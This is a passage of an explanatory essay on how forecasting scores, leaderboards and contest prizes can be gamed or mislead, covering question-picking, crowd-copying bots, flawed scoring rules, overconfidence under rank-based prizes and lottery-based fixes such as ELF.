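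One of Kurzweil's defenders made a version of this argument under Armstrong's post. Kurzweil had predicted a tipping point for solar power around 2010, and solar power in Spain matched the price of grid electricity in 2012. The defender thought that marking the prediction wrong ignored how much Kurzweil got right about the larger trend.

Better questions can solve part of the problem of vague dates. If a forecaster spreads probability over several possible dates instead of naming one, a miss of two years is penalized much less than a miss of twenty, and nobody has to decide whether 2012 is "around 2010".

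For larger claims, an organiser can write a group of smaller questions that would tend to come out differently if the claim were true. Kurzweil's general idea that computers would blend into everyday life might become five questions, on matters such as how many adults wear a device that runs software, or how many phone calls use automatic translation. Suppose a believer gives each a probability of 80% and a sceptic gives each 30%. If a single question resolves yes, that result was 2.7 times as likely on the believer's view. If exactly four of the five resolve yes, the comparison is

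(0.8⁴ × 0.2) / (0.3⁴ × 0.7) ≈ 14.

The five questions together are much stronger evidence than any one of them, and one badly worded question can't decide the matter alone. But only questions on which the two sides disagree add evidence. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent. If one new chip would make all five events happen together, the true figure is closer to 2.7.

The organiser also has to choose the questions before the outcomes are known, ideally with both sides agreeing to the list. Otherwise the believer can selectively report the indicators that happened to rise. Even a fair list can leave out what matters. For example, every measure of trade between two countries can improve just before they go to war.

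Another approach is to keep the large question and have a panel judge it. For example, forecasters could answer "Will at least four of these seven named historians say in January 2031 that the war has ended?" This question is closer to what people care about, but forecasters must predict the historians' opinions as well as the war, much as Polymarket's traders had to predict the judgments of journalists and token owners. A panel works best when its judges are independent and explain in advance how they would treat the obvious borderline cases.

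Neither method will work for some claims. A historian may be right that a war has changed how a country sees itself, and readers can learn from the argument even if they can't score it. But they shouldn't accept it as a successful prediction if the historian cites it as one ten years later.

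## Picking easy questions and exploiting the scoring rule

A forecaster who files every prediction in advance, uses one account and answers only clearly worded questions can still end up with a misleading record by choosing easy questions. Gregory Lewis points out in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* that anyone can get a Brier score near zero by forecasting the obvious, for example by giving an event a 0% chance the day before the deadline when it still hasn't happened.

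### Which questions improve an average

Suppose a forecaster has a mean Brier score of 0.09 and knows the true probability of every event. Sempere and Lawsen worked out which new questions would improve that average.

Someone who reports the true probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), the lowest that any report can achieve. A new question improves the average only if this expected score is below 0.09. Since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, q must be below 10% or above 90%. So the forecaster should skip every question between those values, where the expected score rises as high as 0.25 at 50%, even when they know the exact odds.

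Some forecasts worsen a good average Brier score whatever happens. A 30% forecast scores at best 0.3² = 0.09, when the event doesn't happen. Any forecast between 30% and 70% scores worse than that, even if it turns out to be on the right side, so it will worsen an average of 0.09 or lower.

Picking easy questions can easily put a worse forecaster ahead of a better one. Suppose a platform offers 50 questions about events with a 5% chance of happening and 50 about events with a 40% chance. Ivy knows the exact probabilities and answers every question. Jon answers only the questions about the 5% events, and he overestimates their probability.

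| | Ivy | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions at 5% | says 5%, expects 0.0475 | says 10%, expects 0.05 |
| 50 questions at 40% | says 40%, expects 0.24 | skips them |
| Expected average | 0.144 | 0.05 |

Ivy forecast better than Jon on every question they both answered, but his average looks almost three times as good. Jon may not have done this on purpose, since people naturally avoid questions they find hard.

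Forecasters can also make a question easier by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, found that 19 of 22 published studies of forecasting skill averaged each person's Brier score only from the day of their first forecast. Under this method, someone who joins in the last week, when the news has mostly settled the question, is not scored on the harder early days.

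Forecasters can also improve their scores by leaving a question early. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public platform that grew out of CSET-Foretell, forecasters could quit a question and be scored only up to that day, according to RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). If scores were simply averaged, someone who left whenever an outcome became uncertain would avoid the days with the worst expected scores. The site's leaderboards used relative scores, which reduce this advantage.

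### What relative scores fix

If the crowd forecast is c and the true probability is q, a forecaster who reports q expects to beat the crowd's Brier score by (c − q)². This advantage depends only on the crowd's error, not on how hard the question is. The forecaster expects no advantage on a coin toss if the crowd also forecasts 50%, but expects to gain 0.04 on an event with a 40% chance if the crowd forecasts 60%. Scoring against the crowd therefore no longer penalizes Ivy for answering hard questions or rewards Jon for answering easy ones that the crowd gets right.

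However, forecasters can now gain by looking for weak crowds. Lewis reports that political questions on Good Judgment Open tend to attract less able forecasters than technical questions do. In the political threads he describes, people write that their candidate is a fighter, while in the technical threads they discuss statistical models of volatility. Someone who sticks to political questions will beat the crowd by more without being a better forecaster.

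An average relative score also discourages small corrections. If the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen, saying 0% beats the crowd by only 0.05² = 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to have relative scores of −0.05 or better, so this perfect forecast would worsen a good forecaster's average. In Lewis's example, the crowd says 2% and the forecaster correctly says 8%. The forecaster will score worse than the crowd 92% of the time and gain only 0.0036 per question on average.

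In reply to Sempere and Lawsen's criticism, BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, said that this is mostly what a platform wants, because relative scores send people to the questions where they can most improve the crowd forecast. He added that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem than question selection. This is a good answer for anyone who uses the crowd forecast, but it doesn't help a reader compare two forecasters who answered different questions. Lewis thinks a comparison with the typical forecaster shows fairly reliably whether someone is above or below par. The size of the gap may reflect the choice of questions.

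### Copying the crowd

Relative scores can also reward people who contribute nothing, such as someone who copies the crowd average. If four people give an event 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, a fifth can copy their average of 50%.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the four | 0.64, 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 |
| Their average | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Copier's score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
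| Copier's relative score | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The copier beats the average member by 0.05 whatever happens. Sempere and Lawsen prove that an average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, because squared error is convex. Copying is therefore better than leaving a question blank, even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. But if a platform subtracts the crowd forecast's own score instead, a copier gets zero, the same as someone who didn't answer. This is why BenRoesch considers copying pointless under his company's system.

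Metaculus (2022) calculated that a simple bot copying the crowd forecast would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. The tournament scored forecasters relative to the crowd's median, so the bot would have scored exactly zero on every question. That would have been enough to win because most people do worse than the median over a whole tournament. Ten friends running the same bot would almost certainly have won most of the prize money between them.

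Copiers also make the crowd forecast worse. They add weight to the current number and, according to Sempere and Lawsen, seldom update their own forecasts, so the crowd forecast responds more slowly to news.

Much of a good score can come from the crowd, as ForecastBench shows. This benchmark, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants can see an earlier market price or crowd forecast for each one. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of these questions, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price participants were shown, and none did demonstrably better. On the benchmark's scale, always forecasting 50% scores 50, and submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The benchmark's own baseline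 models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might credit the models with skill that came mostly from the market.

### Keeping information from rivals

Ranking forecasters against each other gives them a reason to keep useful facts to themselves. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising it was better not to share.

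Misleading people would work even better than silence, because it makes the comparison group's forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this an urgent problem on forecasting platforms, but they describe a cautionary example from PredictIt, a prediction market. In 2017 a little-known group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected that the people behind the poll mainly wanted to fool the press, and secondarily to profit from trading. Delphi Analytica denied that it existed to move markets.

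Good Judgment Open has some protection against misleading arguments because users can see one another's probabilities. They can notice when someone writes a persuasive case for "yes" while giving it 10%. But this visibility also makes forecasts easier to copy.

### How Good Judgment Open rewarded exaggeration

The problems so far arise even if everyone reports their true probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen also found that Good Judgment Open's rule rewarded people for misreporting them. The platform gave each forecast a Brier score for every day it stood and averaged those scores over the days the question was open.

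The Brier score is proper on any one day, but the number of days a question stays open depends on the outcome. A question about whether a prime minister will leave office this year closes on the day the prime minister leaves, so it can only close early with a "yes".

A question might ask whether an event will happen within two days. The event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and, if it hasn't happened, a 20% chance on the second. The chance that it doesn't happen at all is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so on day one the true probability that it will happen is 36%. If it happens that day, the question closes and the forecast made on day one, p, determines the whole score. Otherwise the question stays open for two days and p determines half of the score.

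| What happens | Chance | Share of the score that p determines | Squared error of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event on day one | 20% | all | (1 − p)² |
| Event on day two | 16% | half | (1 − p)² |
| No event | 64% | half | p² |

Multiplying the chances by the shares gives p's contribution to the expected score:

(0.20 + 0.08)(1 − p)² + 0.32p² = 0.28(1 − p)² + 0.32p².

This expression is lowest when p = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.32), or about 47%. A forecaster who says 47% on day one and 20% on day two expects a score of 0.213 over the whole question, compared with 0.220 for one who honestly says 36% on day one and then 20% on day two.

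Dividing by two days every time, even if the question closes after one, fixes this. The day-one forecast then determines half the score in all three cases, and its contribution becomes 0.18(1 − p)² + 0.32p². This is lowest at p = 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%, the true probability.

Longer questions can create much larger distortions. In Sempere and Lawsen's main example, a question stays open for a year, but the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. The score-maximizing forecast for those two weeks is 74%. If an event had a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance later, the score-maximizing forecast that day would be about 88%. The paper gives 99.86% for this case, which doesn't match its own method.

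Forecasters may respond to these incentives without noticing them, since they learn from their scores. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a Good Judgment Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would stop being Thailand's prime minister by April 2021. They think the crowd's early forecasts were too high, which fits their theory. But one question is weak evidence, because the crowd may have misjudged Thai politics.

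The flaw also raises doubts about how Good Judgment chose its superforecasters, since it recruited from the top 2% of forecasters on the public site. It may have affected research too, because the Good Judgment Project had improved its crowd forecasts by pushing them towards 0% or 100%, which the flawed rule can reward even when it makes the forecasts less accurate. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small, partly because such distortions gained 10% to 20% in their examples and the project beat rival teams by far more.

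Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the intelligence community's tournament, but other participants voted against a correction. Its private platform for superforecasters used a proper rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed, so anyone who cites a Good Judgment Open score should check how the site calculated it. Old scores can remain available after the rules behind them are no longer used. For example, RAND keeps the leaderboards of its closed Forecasting Initiative in a permanent archive.

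Metaculus avoids the flaw by averaging scores over a question's full scheduled length, with a score of zero for any time after an early resolution. Its example is a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as "yes". Under this method, people who correctly predict an early event get disappointingly small scores, and Metaculus has had to explain this to confused users.

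Even a proper rule works as intended only if forecasters care equally about points they will earn next month and points they will earn in four years. A top forecaster on CSET-Foretell admitted in a comment to caring less about the later points. The question was whether the American government would bring an antitrust case against any of three technology companies by January 2025. Forecasting "yes" could earn many points soon, while forecasting "no" would take years to earn them, and by then the forecaster expected not to care.

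### Spikes on whole numbers

Some bot builders found a different weakness in questions whose answer is a number. Forecasters enter their probability distribution as a curve, and their score depends on the curve's height at the actual answer. The area under the curve is fixed, so raising the curve in one place means lowering it elsewhere.

Some quantities can only be whole numbers, such as how many aircraft Airbus delivers in a month. If the platform accepts a probability curve that includes fractions such as 61.4, a bot can put all its probability on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution".

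Suppose two forecasters both think every whole number from 0 to 20 is equally likely. One draws a flat probability density, while the other draws 21 spikes, each a fifth of a unit wide. Both give each number a probability of about 4.8%. But the spikes are five times as high as the flat line, so the second forecaster's log score is better by ln 5, or about 1.6, whatever the answer.

Metaculus describes this as an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill in its account of the bot tournament it ran from January to April 2026. Bots submit their curves through a programming interface and can specify every point, while people have to shape theirs on a screen. When staff find a question with this problem, they convert it to a "discrete" one, which treats each possible answer separately. The Airbus question became one with 152 outcomes, the whole numbers from 0 to 150 plus "more than 150". Spikes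 then gain nothing, because fractions are no longer possible answers.

The log score worked properly, since fractional deliveries were impossible and the spiked curve was therefore more accurate. The problem was the question format, which let forecasters earn points for a fact everyone knew. The fix also depends on staff spotting every such question, though they can convert questions after launch.

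The same interface rejects curves that put little or no probability within the question's permitted range, which prevents extremely bad scores. A minor side effect, which Metaculus acknowledges, is that bots escape penalties for their very worst numeric forecasts.

### What each defence distorts

Organisers can reduce question-picking by requiring a minimum coverage, meaning the share of questions answered. ForecastBench lists only AI models that answered at least 95% of its questions, and it treats missing answers as 50%. If an event with a 5% chance doesn't happen, a missing answer gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a careless guess of 10% gets 0.01. This gives forecasters a strong reason to answer every question, and the obvious choice for those with little time or knowledge is to copy the crowd's forecast. High coverage also reflects having the time to keep up, which Lewis calls "activity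 loading". This puts good forecasters with demanding jobs at a disadvantage.

Sempere, in *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions*, suggests filling in the crowd median for questions a forecaster skips. Skipping a question then neither helps nor hurts a forecaster relative to the crowd, but someone who answered nothing would have the crowd's excellent Brier score. The method also gives no extra credit to the first people to forecast a question. Schuler and colleagues note that filling in the group's average for the days before a person's first forecast still rewards waiting, because the group usually improves as news arrives.

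Schuler and colleagues propose a Brier score that gives more weight to errors made later, when forecasting is easier. They tested it on a four-year tournament with 9,694 forecasters and recommend it as the default, partly because superforecasters did best on it. That is a weak reason, since earlier researchers had identified the superforecasters by their accuracy. The rule also gives the least weight to early forecasts, which are the most useful to someone who has to plan ahead. Schuler and colleagues argue that a person who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky at first.

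Requiring everyone to answer the same full set of questions prevents question-picking. It also drives away people who have time for ten questions but not a hundred, or who know about only one subject, and BenRoesch's complaint suggests that platforms can't easily do without them. Luck also has a large effect on scores from short sets. Lewis's results on Good Judgment Open's small sets ranged from the top 0.1% to well below average. Forecasters can still choose which contests to enter and which results to advertise.

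In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the crowd forecast at the start of tournament questions to stop forecasters from copying it. In the tournaments that followed, it counted coverage only during the hidden period, so a bot that waits to copy the crowd has zero coverage and wins nothing. A bot could still get coverage by forecasting 50% until the crowd forecast appears and then copying it. Using data from two past tournaments, Metaculus estimated that hiding the crowd forecast for 20% to 30% of each question's duration would have put such a bot in the bottom half.

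While the crowd forecast is hidden, the public can't see it either, although providing it is one of the platform's main purposes. Metaculus says it would hide the crowd forecast permanently if it cared only about rewarding accuracy. Hiding it also doesn't stop people from copying a prediction market on the same event.

A platform can instead score each person's forecast as it stands at one set moment. Metaculus calls this a spot score. Metaculus often uses the moment when the crowd forecast appears, though its bot tournament used the moment each question closed. Under this rule, nobody gains by joining late or making small daily updates. But a forecaster who knows the moment can ignore the question until just before it, and has no reason to revise the forecast afterwards. The score therefore doesn't measure how well people respond to news, which is an important skill on long questions.

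Finally, a platform can add up scores instead of averaging them. Correcting the crowd from 5% to 0% then always helps, because any gain raises the total. Since March 2024 Metaculus has ranked people in new tournaments by the sum of their peer scores, with zero for any question they skip. Summing also stops a newcomer with three lucky answers from topping the table. The distortion is that quantity can beat quality, as two bots in the 2026 tournament show:

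| Bot | Average score per question | Questions answered | Total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preseen-Atlas | 18.25 | 290 | 5,293 | 2nd |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 18.26 | 228 | 4,162 | 5th |

The two were equally accurate on average, but the one that answered 62 fewer questions finished three places lower.

According to its announcement, Metaculus also publishes two general accuracy leaderboards. One averages peer scores, which suits people who research a few questions deeply. The other adds up "baseline" scores, which compare a forecast with chance, and suits people who answer a lot of questions. Copying the crowd's forecast is a good strategy on the second, because the crowd usually beats chance by a wide margin. Publishing both is better than publishing only one, but it lets forecasters advertise whichever ranking makes them look better.

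Lewis doesn't think any formula can escape these trade-offs. He cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it. A ranking that affects people's reputations might also lead the weakest forecasters to quit, even though they would benefit from the practice and their information would improve the crowd forecast. He advises treating scores as useful indicators rather than targets. This suits a community of hobbyists, but an employer choosing between two candidates still has to compare them somehow.

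The remedy for dummy accounts is to compare two forecasters only on questions they both answered. This also works against question-picking if the comparison includes only the days when both had a forecast standing. If they share too few questions, each forecaster's score should appear next to the crowd's score for the same questions and days, with the number of questions that forecaster skipped. Dominus similarly proposes drawing a line across the ForecastBench leaderboard at the score a participant would get by submitting the price they were shown. As of August 2026, 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries were on or below that line.

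## Tournament prizes that reward overconfidence

Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only in forecasters who want the best expected score. Most contests award prizes by rank, and a forecaster who wants to come first may improve their chances by misreporting their beliefs.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a prize can reward overconfidence, using an example with two forecasters and one event. Suppose Kate believes the event has an 80% chance, Leo believes 90%, and the better Brier score wins a prize. If both are honest, Leo wins if the event happens and Kate wins if it doesn't, so Kate gives herself a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

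The exaggeration worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.16 to 0.1825, but it quadruples her chance of the prize. Leo can reason the same way and say 97%, and both can keep raising their forecasts until they reach 100%. If a coin toss settles ties, neither gains by lowering their forecast, because a lower forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen. The organiser ends up with two forecasts of 100% from people who believe 80% and 90%.

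Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who each receive a payment from a proper scoring rule plus a weighted bonus for outscoring the other. In their model, a competitive forecaster should typically push reports towards 0% or 100%.

Even a small weight on the bonus gives Kate a reason to exaggerate. Going just above 90% lowers her expected score by about 0.01 and raises her chance of the bonus by 0.6. If the bonus has weight w and the score has weight 1 − w, exaggerating benefits her when 0.6w > 0.01(1 − w), which is true when w is above about 1.6%. This assumes she knows what Leo will say. In the model she has to guess, so the threshold is less sharp.

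Competition can lead forecasters with well-calibrated beliefs to exaggerate their forecasts and so look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler note that a decision maker who understands the exaggeration can correct for it, but leaderboard readers seldom know which entrants were trying to win the prize.

### What contest winners have admitted

Kaggle, a site for data science contests, runs an annual contest on the American college basketball tournament. Entrants give a probability for every possible pairing of teams. The statistician Andrew Landgraf won in 2017 against more than 440 competitors, according to Battelle's *The Statistician Way to Win Your College Hoops Bracket*. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modelled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with "the highest chance of finishing with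 a prize", which meant a place in the top five.

Arfa (2015), who came 79th of 341 teams in an earlier year, advised others to "gamble more" by adjusting their predictions for a few games by hand. He observed that most of the top teams had done this, but so had most of the bottom teams, which interviews with winners leave out.

LaRock (2026) gives the opposite advice in *Fail Better, Then Finish 21st*. He finished 21st of 3,485 entries after he stopped nudging his model's predictions towards upsets. If the model's probabilities are right, changing a 93% forecast to 88% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. His algebra is right for the average score, but a contest is played only once, and the changed forecast scores better whenever the upset happens.

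Suppose an entrant thinks a game is an even match but forecasts 100% instead of 50%. Half the time the Brier score for that game improves from 0.25 to 0, and half the time it worsens to 1. This makes the entrant's average score worse in expectation, but it may improve the chance of coming first out of thousands.

The entry form for a 2022 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten told people that they had nothing to gain by giving dishonest answers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, called this "totally false", according to the blog's *Who Predicted 2022*, and wrote, "I don't care about expected score, just probability of doing very well". The contest's winner had also aimed for the best chance of winning, in a remark that Paleka and colleagues quote. The winner divided the chance that a set of answers was accurate by the number of competitors likely to give similar answers.

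These admissions show that some successful entrants exaggerate, but not how often it works. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a contest with 10 yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants:

- Ten were skilled and honest.
- Ten were equally skilled but made all their forecasts somewhat more extreme.
- Five were equally skilled but took the question they thought closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random.
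- Ten were unskilled.

Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on one question were the most likely to reach the top five, followed by the unskilled entrants. The honest skilled forecasters were the least likely to.

### Longer contests and runaway leaders

Adding questions weakens this incentive because each gamble affects a smaller part of the total score. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five numeric questions competed against 30 rivals. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% with one distorted forecast and 17.3% with two. Once a tournament had roughly ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

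*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that honesty is not always the best policy in a forecasting contest, however many questions there are, contrary to what many people have concluded about long contests. The counterexample involves a forecaster who is far better than everyone else.

Suppose Mia knows which outcome of each of 32 events has a 90% chance. Her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. If Mia says 90%, she beats them as long as fewer than 30% of the events go against her. If she says 70%, she still beats them when almost 40% go against her, so her chance of losing falls from about 1 in 1,200 to about 1 in 180,000. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a basketball team that is ahead and runs down the clock. Mia gains very little, but the organiser gets forecasts of 70% for events that she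 knows have a 90% chance.

They think such a dominant forecaster is rare. They also show that two closely matched rivals will report roughly what they believe if they are uncertain enough about each other's forecasts. They expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong forecasters, because each has to beat the best of the others. They suggest revealing less of the leaderboard during a contest, so that entrants are less sure whether they are far ahead or far behind.

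### One bet behind every answer

A longer contest gives little protection against overconfidence if one uncertain event affects many of the answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024, before the presidential election. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under each possible winner and averages the two, but one who wants to top the ranking can pick a winner and answer every question as if that candidate had won.

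Suppose A and B are equally likely to win the election. Each of 40 questions asks about a policy that has an 80% chance of being adopted if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. The honest forecast for every question is therefore 50%. The table shows the expected average Brier scores.

| Forecaster | If A wins | If B wins | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% to everything | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
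| Assumes A will win and says 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Assumes B will win and says 20% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The honest forecaster has the best score on average, but whoever wins the election, one of the two gamblers will probably come first. Adding questions makes this more likely, because luck on individual policies evens out while the effect of the election remains. The winning gambler's record then looks like 40 separate pieces of evidence, although most of the advantage comes from one lucky guess about the election.

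This can happen unintentionally. If organisers test many AI systems with different political leanings, the one whose leaning matches the result will rank too high. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current systems bet consistently on one scenario, because their answers to related questions often conflict.

One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, with a different major event in each. Someone who bets on three independent, evenly matched contests gets all three right only one time in eight. Organisers could also ask each question twice, once on the condition that A wins the election and once on the condition that B wins, and cancel the version whose condition isn't met. An honest forecaster can then answer 80% to one and 20% to the other, and guessing the winner no longer helps. This doubles the number of questions.

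### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking the winner can be strictly truthful only if it uses chance. Under a strictly truthful rule, every forecaster is more likely to win by reporting their true beliefs than by reporting anything else, whatever those beliefs are and whatever their rivals do.

The proof is easiest to follow with one event. Once the rivals have made their forecasts, any probability Kate reports has one of four results: she always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. But she could report infinitely many probabilities, so at least two must have the same result. If those are 70% and 71%, she is just as likely to win by saying 71% when she believes 70%. More events allow more results, but still a finite number, so the same argument applies.

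Their alternative is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. For one event with n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Give each forecaster a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better.
2. Subtract the average score of all the other forecasters.
3. Divide the result by n and add 1/n. This is the forecaster's chance of winning.
4. Draw the winner at random using those chances.

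The chances are never negative and always add up to 1. Kate's forecast can't change her rivals' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by forecasting honestly. The subtraction comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which used it to set payments. Dividing each score by the total of everyone's scores wouldn't work, because the total depends on the outcome, which would tempt forecasters to shift their forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

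If Kate forecasts 80% and Leo forecasts 90%, Kate's chance of winning the lottery is 48.5% if the event happens and 58.5% if it doesn't. If she believes her own 80% forecast, her overall chance of winning is 50.5%.

| Kate says | Her chance if the better score wins | Her chance under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Honest forecasting is now the best strategy, but only by a point or two. ELF also barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones, because no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. In a contest with 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 2% of the time.

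A second version, I-ELF, is for contests with many independent questions. It holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better forecaster has a slightly higher chance of winning each lottery and, with enough questions, is almost certain to win the most.

It can take a very long time for the better forecaster to win reliably. Suppose every event in a contest has an 80% chance of happening, and Kate forecasts 80% each time while Leo forecasts 90%. The table gives the approximate chance that Kate, the better forecaster, wins.

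| Questions | Best total score wins, if both are honest | I-ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 54% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 62% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84% |

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, report that with n entrants, the number of questions needed under ELF grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n when the best total score wins and everyone is honest. With 1,000 entrants, that is roughly a thousandfold difference. Another proposal, adding random noise to the final totals, needs far fewer questions than ELF, but forecasters then report only approximately what they believe. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no significant contest that has used either method, and they think one important reason is that both pick winners partly at random.

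Sempere and Lawsen also recommend lotteries for small tournaments, but note that people will still exaggerate if the title of best forecaster is worth more to them than the money. Keeping the winners anonymous would remove that motive, but then nobody could use the result as a track record.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose WOMAC, a scoring method without a lottery. It scores each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants, roughly the top 5%, instead of against what happened. Someone who said 6% therefore avoids a huge penalty if an event with a 5% chance occurs. Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on 50 questions from Astral Codex Ten's 2023 contest, using the 1,683 people who answered all of them. WOMAC scores predicted people's accuracy on other questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. But old data can't show whether people would be more honest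 under the new rule, and the rule penalises a forecaster who correctly disagrees with the other top entrants.

### Exaggeration and the crowd forecast

Organisers who want only a good crowd forecast may not mind some exaggeration. Witkowski and colleagues summarise a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, who modelled forecasters with both public and private information. In this model, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts.

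An average of honest forecasts relies too heavily on what everyone already knows. Suppose a factory will sell 100 machines, a public report predicts 80, and many forecasters have private estimates scattered evenly around 100. If each honestly gives the report and their own estimate equal weight, the average forecast is 90. If they try to stand out by giving their own estimate three-quarters of the weight, the average is 95. Each person's forecast is typically less accurate, but the average improves because the private errors cancel out and the report's error has less effect.

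Witkowski and colleagues reply that methods such as pushing the average forecast towards 0% or 100% consistently beat simple averaging and can use honest forecasts. The 2013 result also doesn't help someone relying on an individual forecaster, because the exaggeration that improves the average makes each forecaster's own numbers less reliable.

### How platforms divide the money

Splitting the prize among many people reduces the reward for gambling. Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores and gives everyone with a positive total a share of the pool proportional to the square of that total, according to *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*. Under the previous system, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged people who fell behind early. Metaculus also considered making shares proportional to the total itself, but found that this gave everyone a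 very small share and the best forecasters too little.

| Total score | Winner takes all | Share by square | Share by total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 64% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| 10 | 0% | 7% | 17% |

Squaring still favours risk somewhat. An even chance of totalling 10 or 30 gives an average square of 500, while a certain 20 gives 400. But gambling also lowers the expected total. Suppose Nora and everyone else think a question is a coin toss, and she says 80% to stand out. She gains 47 points if right and loses 92 if wrong, an average loss of 22. If her rivals' totals stay the same and she has a small share of the pool, the gamble raises her expected prize only when her total from other questions is below about 119.

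A single gamble like this therefore makes sense in a short tournament but not for the leaders of a long one. Metaculus's seasonal bot tournaments have a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions, and the leaders' total scores can reach the thousands.

The squared rule does much less to discourage a bet on an election. Suppose Nora has 500 points from other questions and answers the 40 policy questions as if A had won. If she is right, she ends up with about 1,270 points. If she is wrong, her total is negative and she wins nothing. Her expected prize roughly triples. The bet would be less profitable if her rivals could revise their forecasts after the election and she earned points for only part of the time. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, the forecasts standing on 17 January decide who shares that contest's $10,000 pool, and later updates count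 only towards Metaculus's general leaderboards.

Manifold faces the same problem in its trading tournaments, where people can win prize money but can't lose any. *Trading tournament payouts*, published by Manifold, says this encourages riskier and more concentrated bets. It proposes adjusting each trader's profit for how many markets they traded, how much of the tournament they covered and how volatile their results were. Someone who bet on one contender's victory through 40 markets would look well diversified by the first measure, so only the volatility adjustment would be likely to reduce their payout.

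## Telling skill from luck

If enough people keep track records, chance alone will produce some impressive ones, even if nobody opens a second account or deletes a failed forecast. Someone who guesses the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions gets 15 or more right about 2% of the time, because 21,700 of the 1,048,576 possible patterns of right and wrong answers contain at least 15 right ones. Among 1,000 guessers, about 21 will do this well.

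One of those records is stronger evidence of skill when the crowd contains more real experts. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 people guess and ten are experts who get 75% of questions right. About 20 guessers and six experts will get at least 15 out of 20, so someone with that record is about three times as likely to be a guesser as an expert. If everyone answers 100 questions, about two guessers and nearly all the experts will get at least 65 right. Getting 65% right over 100 questions is therefore much better evidence of skill than getting 75% right over 20.

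Counting right answers also wastes information, since it treats a 55% forecast the same as a 95% one. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) calls it an extremely inefficient way to compare forecasters. The Brier score does better, but it still needs more questions than most people expect.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose Omar knows the true probability of every event and Pia is always ten percentage points off. If every event has a 50% chance of happening, Omar says 50% and scores 0.25 each time. Pia says 40% or 60%, and scores 0.16 when she leans the right way and 0.36 when she doesn't. In the long run she averages 0.26, which is 0.01 worse than Omar. But on any single question, luck moves her score 0.10 above or below that average.

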